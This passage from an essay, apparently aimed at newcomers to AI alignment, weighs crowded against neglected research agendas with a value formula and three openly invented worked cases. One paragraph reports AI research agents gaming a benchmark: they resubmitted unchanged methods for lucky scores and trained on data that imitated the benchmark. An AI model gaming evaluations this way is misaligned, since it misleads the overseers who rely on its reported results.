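An AI agent can replace her more completely than a person can. In the displacement example, her counterfactual share was 60% instead of 10% because taking the job freed the runner-up to work elsewhere. Taking a job that an agent would have done adds no such benefit if the agent's operator can already run another copy elsewhere. If she would produce 1 in the job and an agent would produce 0.9, she adds only 0.1 by taking it, unless computing power or human supervision is scarce.

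Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of model use at about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. One researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The agents' figure excludes the processors used for training, but the comparison still suggests that proposing another training method for an existing benchmark is becoming a poor use of a newcomer's year. Iterative alignment, the largest agenda in Arb Research's count, contains a lot of this work.

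That doesn't make the whole agenda a bad choice, because someone has to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. A good benchmark may be more useful than it used to be, since agents can start work on it the same day.

A bad benchmark can do more damage for the same reason. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Others used training data that imitated the benchmark. Someone who can tell a real improvement from noise, as Chanin did for SAEBench, becomes more useful when agents produce hundreds of results a week.

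The agents also tended to copy the dominant approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. As with the twenty researchers who share an assumption, a person with a different approach could add more than another agent. But she might not be more original than the agents. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a language model rated as novel, the winning method for sycophancy scored 64 for novelty, compared with 36 for the human ideas.

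Some alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated research on these tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers might then wrongly believe that a system is aligned. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did notice the errors in the agents' papers, but these reviewers had spent months on the same questions. If agents take over more of the routine work, alignment will need people with such knowledge, and newcomers will have fewer easy projects to learn from.

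A newcomer can give a project with a clear score to an AI agent for a weekend before she commits to it. If the agent gets close to what she hoped to achieve in six months, she could spend those months testing whether the score measures what it should, or choose a question that doesn't have a clear score.

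## Making the decision: a procedure and three worked cases

To choose between two options, a newcomer can estimate the same few quantities for each and compare the totals. Most of her estimates will be guesses, but the calculation will still show which guess the answer depends on, and she can often improve one guess in a week.

### The procedure

1. Name the specific question she would work on, not just the agenda.
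2. Count the people who will be working on that question when her first results appear.
3. Choose a plausible returns curve and a rival one, and work out what one more typical person would add under each.
4. Multiply by her personal fit and her counterfactual share.
5. Add learning value.
6. Do the same for what she would really do otherwise.
7. Change one input at a time until the answer reverses.
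8. Get evidence on the input that needs the smallest believable change to reverse it.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into one formula:

value = c × (m × f + T × v × g)

Here m is what a typical extra person adds in the first year, f is the candidate's fit, and c is her counterfactual share. T is the number of later years she spends in research, v is what a typical person adds in each of those years, and g is the increase in her productivity from what she learned. The share c multiplies both the first-year and later-year terms because a person who takes a training place deprives the runner-up of that training. If nobody else loses training, c applies only to the first-year term.

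Step 1 is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a question look neglected by describing it narrowly enough. Perhaps nobody else is testing whether SAE features are stable in one layer of one model, but a dozen people may be about to publish results that would make the test pointless. She should count everyone whose results could replace hers. She must also describe the question equally narrowly when she estimates its promise. If five people work on her question and 100 work on the whole agenda, crediting her question with the whole agenda's promise could make her overestimate her contribution twentyfold.

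Lists of new grants help with step 2, since the recipients will be publishing at about the same time as she is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first awards from its Alignment Project. They include a grant to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere to apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI. A newcomer with the same plan would miss these economists if she counted only the staff of AI safety organisations.

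In step 6, people often compare an actual offer in a crowded agenda with an imaginary job in an uncrowded one, with a salary and a good supervisor. Someone who hasn't been offered that job should compare her actual offer with what she could start next month.

Personal fit probably needs the widest range of values in step 7. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimated how productive researchers believe they are, using a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Those who think they can produce a lot of knowledge with extra money and time should be willing to give up more salary for them. Within narrow fields, the estimate for researchers at the 90th percentile was about 29 times that for researchers at the 10th. The paper treats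 this figure as a plausible upper bound, partly because the choices were hypothetical.

Those are differences between people, though, and a newcomer is comparing two options for herself. If she is very capable, she will probably do well in both. Suppose that productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 29-fold spread in each of two agendas, and that a person's productivity in one has a 0.9 correlation with her productivity in the other. Half of all researchers would then be at least 1.5 times as productive in their better agenda as in the other, and a fifth would be at least 2.1 times as productive. Under logarithmic returns, a difference of that size could offset a twofold difference in headcount but not a tenfold one.

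### Cheap evidence

*How to make career decisions and have impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends starting with the test that an option is most likely to fail, and choosing tests whose results are hard to predict. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* instead orders tests by how long they take, starting with a few hours of reading, then up to 20 hours of conversations, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then a commitment of two months or more. The two orders are usually the same, because a conversation is often enough to rule an option out.

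Research group leaders are the most useful people to ask. A newcomer can ask them what they would do with one more person and what they would drop with one fewer. Both answers describe marginal value directly, without a returns curve. The second is harder to inflate because it concerns existing work. If a leader with eight people would drop a follow-up that nobody is waiting for, a ninth person probably wouldn't add much. If the leader would have to abandon a dataset that three other teams need, the group is short of people.

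Leaders who are recruiting have a reason to make the extra project sound important. To correct for this, the person deciding can write each leader's answer on a separate card, without naming the agenda or the group, and ask an experienced researcher to rank the cards by how much they want to see the work done.

Lists of open problems show what researchers in a field wanted to do but had no time for. A problem that has stayed on a list for a year may be a real gap, or it may be too hard, too dull or no longer worth solving. She can usually find out which by emailing the person who listed it to ask whether they still want the answer and whether anyone has tried.

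Funders see many proposals that never become public. A list of past grants shows what the money bought on average, so it is better to ask funders about the last grant they accepted and the first they rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives nine fictionalised examples of grants near that line. One is $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends turning parts of an SAE into readable programs. Another is $65,000 for three people to spend three months on a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models. The post doesn't identify which grants the fund accepted. The fund's earlier post, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, describes what its managers might support at different levels of funding.

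These examples are now mostly of historical interest, because the fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. EA Funds, which hosted it, has launched a Transformative AI Fund in its place and plans to publish quarterly reports explaining what the new fund supported and why. It expects to publish the first by the end of the year. According to *Closing the LTFF*, most of the remaining money will go through a new funding system called Lightcone Commons, in which evaluators rank projects by priority. An evaluator may not be able to discuss individual applications but could describe the kind of project that came just above and just below the cut-off.

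She should listen for why the funder stopped making grants. If it ran out of money while good proposals in the crowded agenda were still waiting, and she needs a grant, she will probably displace someone nearly as good, so her counterfactual share is low. If the funder had money left and stopped because the remaining proposals were poor, capable people are scarce and her share is closer to 1. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The other 41 shortlisted proposals were good enough to develop in full but received no grant, and UK AISI may be willing to describe in general terms what they lacked.

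A two-week trial gives her some evidence about her fit, but less than it seems to. 80,000 Hours cites a review of a century of hiring research in which short work samples had a correlation of 0.33 with later performance. If sample scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, the candidate who does better of two on the sample will do better in the job only about 61% of the time. Comparing one person in two agendas is a different problem, but nothing suggests it is much easier. In two weeks she will find out whether she dislikes the daily work or can't get the experiments to run, but she won't reliably learn whether her fit is 1.0 or 1.3. The average of five experienced people's predictions may be a better guide to that.

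### A graduate with an offer of a mentored place

Every input in the three cases below is an invention. They show how the procedure works and how easily some of its answers change.

A recent graduate has an offer of a one-year place with a good supervisor in a crowded agenda. A typical extra person there adds 1 unit in a year, and her fit is 1, so she would produce 1 unit. She expects the supervision to raise her productivity by 30% in five later years of research, during which a typical person would add 2 units a year. That adds 5 × 2 × 0.3 = 3 units, for a total of 4. Her counterfactual share is c, so the place is worth 4c.

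Her alternative is to work alone on an uncrowded agenda that is equally promising and has a quarter as many people. Under logarithmic returns, a typical extra person adds 4 units there. Without a supervisor her fit is only 0.3, so she would produce 1.2 units. She would also learn less, and her 10% gain would be worth 1 unit over the same five years. Nobody would lose a place, so the total is 2.2 units.

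The mentored place is better only if c is above 0.55. If only the first year's results counted, it would be the worse choice even if c were 1, so the case for joining the crowded agenda depends on what she learns there.

| What changes | Mentored place | Working alone | Share needed for the place to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4c | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Square-root returns, so an extra person in the uncrowded agenda adds 2 | 4c | 1.6 | 0.40 |
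| Her fit when working alone is 0.5 | 4c | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| The place raises her later productivity by 20% | 3c | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| She stays in research for two later years | 2.2c | 1.6 | 0.73 |

If the place raised her later productivity by less than 12%, no counterfactual share would be high enough. A supervisor's reputation and past fellows' success in finding jobs are both poor bases for estimating that gain. She could ask two former students which decisions they now make differently because of the supervisor.

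She doesn't have to guess c directly. Suppose the runner-up is just like her. Whoever takes the place, one of them produces 4 units there and the other produces 2.2 working alone, for a total of 6.2. If she didn't work on alignment, the runner-up would take the place and produce 4. Her presence therefore adds 2.2, which is 55% of the 4 units she would produce in the place. This is the break-even point, as expected, because swapping two identical people doesn't change the total.

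So the decision depends on how the runner-up differs from her. If the runner-up could produce 3 units without the place, c rises to 0.75 and she should accept. If the runner-up would leave alignment altogether, c falls to 0 and she should decline, assuming the runner-up would do as well in the place as she would. A chance that the place would stay empty favours accepting. If the runner-up is otherwise identical to her, a 10% chance that it would stay empty raises c to about 0.6.

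80,000 Hours' *How to investigate your career uncertainties and make a judgement call* recommends investigating until the expected value of learning more is less than the effort it takes. Suppose she thinks c is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Accepting is then worth 2.4 units on average, slightly more than the 2.2 from working alone. If she could learn c first, she would accept if it was 0.8, for 3.2 units, and work alone if it was 0.4, for 2.2. That averages 2.7, so knowing c is worth 0.3 units, as much as she would produce in three months alone. Spending a few days asking the programme about its waiting list would be well worth the time, even if the answers only narrowed the range for c.

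### An engineer who could build a tool

An experienced software engineer can either build a tool for a crowded agenda of 100 people or do ordinary research on an agenda of ten. The tool would make the 100 people 2% more productive. With k = 1 for the crowded agenda and logarithmic returns, this adds ln 1.02, or 0.020, for each year that people use it. The smaller agenda is half as promising (k = 0.5), and her fit for research is 0.3, so she would add 0.3 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.015, there.

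The tool is ahead by about a third, which is a small margin for inputs this rough. It loses if the productivity gain is below 1.5%, if her fit for research is 0.4 instead of 0.3, or if there is more than about a one-in-four chance that somebody else would supply an equivalent tool at the same time.

The choice of returns curve matters less. With square-root returns in both agendas and the same values of k, the tool adds about 0.10 and the research 0.024. The tool's lead grows to a factor of four because returns in the large agenda diminish more slowly. She can therefore set the curve aside and find out whether anyone would use the tool and whether someone else is about to release it.

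If all 100 people work 40 hours a week, the tool has to save its users 60 hours a week between them to reach a gain of 1.5%. With twelve regular users, that is five hours each. That is a demanding target, but she can test it. In a two-week trial, she could build a rough version, give it to five researchers and compare how long a task they already do every week takes with and without it. She could also ask an AI agent to write the same tool, and reconsider if the agent nearly finishes it in a weekend.

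Her third option is to build a tool for the smaller agenda. Making its researchers 2% more productive would add only 0.010. But an agenda of ten people may lack basic software, so a large gain could be easier to achieve there. A 10% gain would add 0.048, more than twice as much as the tool for the crowded agenda, and a gain of about 4% would be enough to match that tool. So the smaller agenda could be the better choice even if she is right to build tools rather than do research.

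### An established researcher with an idea of her own

A researcher with several years' experience in a crowded agenda of 100 people wants to leave it to pursue her own idea. In the crowded agenda, k is 1 and her fit is 1.5, so she adds 0.015 a year. Four other people are working on something close to her idea, so n would be 5 with her included. She estimates that k is 0.3 and her fit is 1 for this idea, so she would add 0.06 a year.

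The idea comes out four times as valuable as staying, even though it is less promising than the crowded agenda and suits her less well. With the other inputs unchanged, it would have to attract 20 people for the two options to be equal. If some of them came because of her work, she could also count what they added, minus what they would have done elsewhere. The result is also fairly safe if another team has had the same idea, because a counterfactual share of 50% would still leave the idea worth twice as much as staying.

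But this calculation assumes that her idea is a working agenda from the first day. She may first have to raise money, write software and find a way to tell whether the method works. Suppose she is planning for three years and spends the first on this setup, producing nothing useful. Suppose also that the idea has only a 30% chance of working, and that her k of 0.3 describes it only if it does.

| Assumption | Own idea over three years | Crowded agenda over three years |
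|---|---|---|
| No start-up costs | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| One year of setting up | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| One year of setting up and a 30% chance of success | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| The same, but she returns to the crowded agenda after a year if the idea fails | 0.057 | 0.045 |

Losing a year to setup isn't enough to make the crowded agenda the better choice. Setup would have to take more than two and a quarter of the three years. The lost year and the risk of failure together do make the crowded agenda better, but not if she can leave the idea early. If she would persist for three years whatever happened, the idea would need at least a 37.5% chance of success. If she would go back to the crowded agenda when the idea hadn't worked after one year, a 17% chance would be enough, or 23% if her output were halved during her first year back.

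This works only if a year is long enough to show that the idea has failed. Before starting, she should look for an early test that would distinguish a bad idea from one that is slow to produce results. If no such test exists, the third row of the table is the realistic one.

A new idea can also be slow to start because it needs a critical mass of people. If both options follow the S-shaped returns curve with a halfway point, h, of 60 people, and k scales each curve, the next person on an idea with five people adds 0.0009. The researcher adds 0.0058 by staying in the crowd, which is more than six times as much. With h still at 60 for the crowded agenda, her idea is the better choice only if its own h is below about 22. So it may be most important to find out how much a handful of people can do. If she can describe a useful result that three people could produce in two years, the need for a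 critical mass is not much of a concern.

Money for this sort of attempt may be getting easier to find. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of programmes for developing individuals but too few for starting new organisations, and says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. Its new fund takes applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. But EA Funds was asking for donations when it made this argument, the new fund had a seed grant of only about $1 million, and EA Funds warned that early decisions would be slower than it wanted. Lightcone Commons expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold a new round about every three months. An idea that fits either funder might need three months of fundraising instead of the year assumed above, but she should ask recent recipients how long they waited.

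### Conditions for leaving

The last row of the table depends on the newcomer noticing the failure and leaving. But people who have worked on something for a year often find a reason to continue. She should therefore write down on her first day what would make her leave and when she will check, then give a copy to someone who will ask her about it.

The break-even points supply most of the conditions. In the three cases, they might be:

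| Person | When to check | Reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate | After three months | The supervisor has missed half of the meetings, or she can't name a decision that the supervision improved |
| Engineer | After six months | The tool saves its users less than 60 hours a week in total |
| Established researcher | After one year | The method fails the early test, or a much simpler method does as well |

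Each condition is something another person could check. "Leave if progress is disappointing" would not help, because her standards for progress would change along the way. She should also include at least one condition about the rest of the field, such as the number of people working on her question tripling or the failure of an assumption that all its projects share. Someone who began SAE research in 2024 and promised in writing to stop if SAEs kept losing to linear probes would have had a clear reason to reconsider in spring 2025.

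80,000 Hours suggests reviewing a career plan after 6 to 24 months, sooner for people who are still learning a lot, or whenever important new information is due. It advises people to seriously consider switching if they have learned something significantly bad about their current path or found an option that might be much better. It also recommends a premortem, which means imagining that the plan has failed and explaining why. The first explanation that comes to mind is a good candidate for a leaving condition. The advice is sensible, but 80,000 Hours offers no evidence that people who set review points make better decisions.

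Deciding whether to leave takes a different calculation from deciding whether to join. By the time the graduate reviews her place, the runner-up has gone elsewhere, and the programme probably can't fill the place halfway through the year. If she leaves, nobody gets the rest of the supervision, so her counterfactual share of the remaining months is close to 1. It can therefore be right to finish a place she should have declined. This doesn't apply to a permanent job, because the employer can advertise it again.

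The established researcher should also ignore the time she has already spent. If she is one year into a project that needs another year of setup, the next three years are worth the same to her as to someone starting today with the same software and experience. What she has built counts only if it makes the remaining work faster.

### Signs of a rationalisation

Someone who already prefers one option can bias the procedure toward it without noticing. In a product of five inputs, raising each by 20% for that option and lowering each by 20% for the other changes the ratio between them by a factor of 7.6. None of the ten adjustments would look dishonest by itself, but together they would be more than enough to reverse the result in the first version of the established researcher's case.

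As one check, she can ask a friend who doesn't know her preference to set the inputs. She should describe the options as A and B, without naming the agendas. If the friend's answer differs from hers, she should investigate the inputs on which they disagree most. She can also check how her estimate changed over time. If she saw a total she disliked and only then changed the returns curve, added learning value or widened the definition of the agenda, she should go back to the first version and make the same change to both options.

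She may also be applying her reasons to only one side of the comparison. People who want to join a crowded agenda tend to count its mentors as an advantage and forget that the runner-up would have benefited from them too. Those who prefer an obscure question tend to count the lack of competitors without asking why nobody else is working on it. An unusual question can be attractive because it is interesting or because it is flattering to be the only person who sees its importance, but neither makes the work more useful.

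The clearest sign that she has already decided is that no answer to her inquiries could change her mind. To check this, she should write down which result would make her choose the other option before she emails a group leader or starts a two-week trial. If she can't think of one, she could skip the trial.
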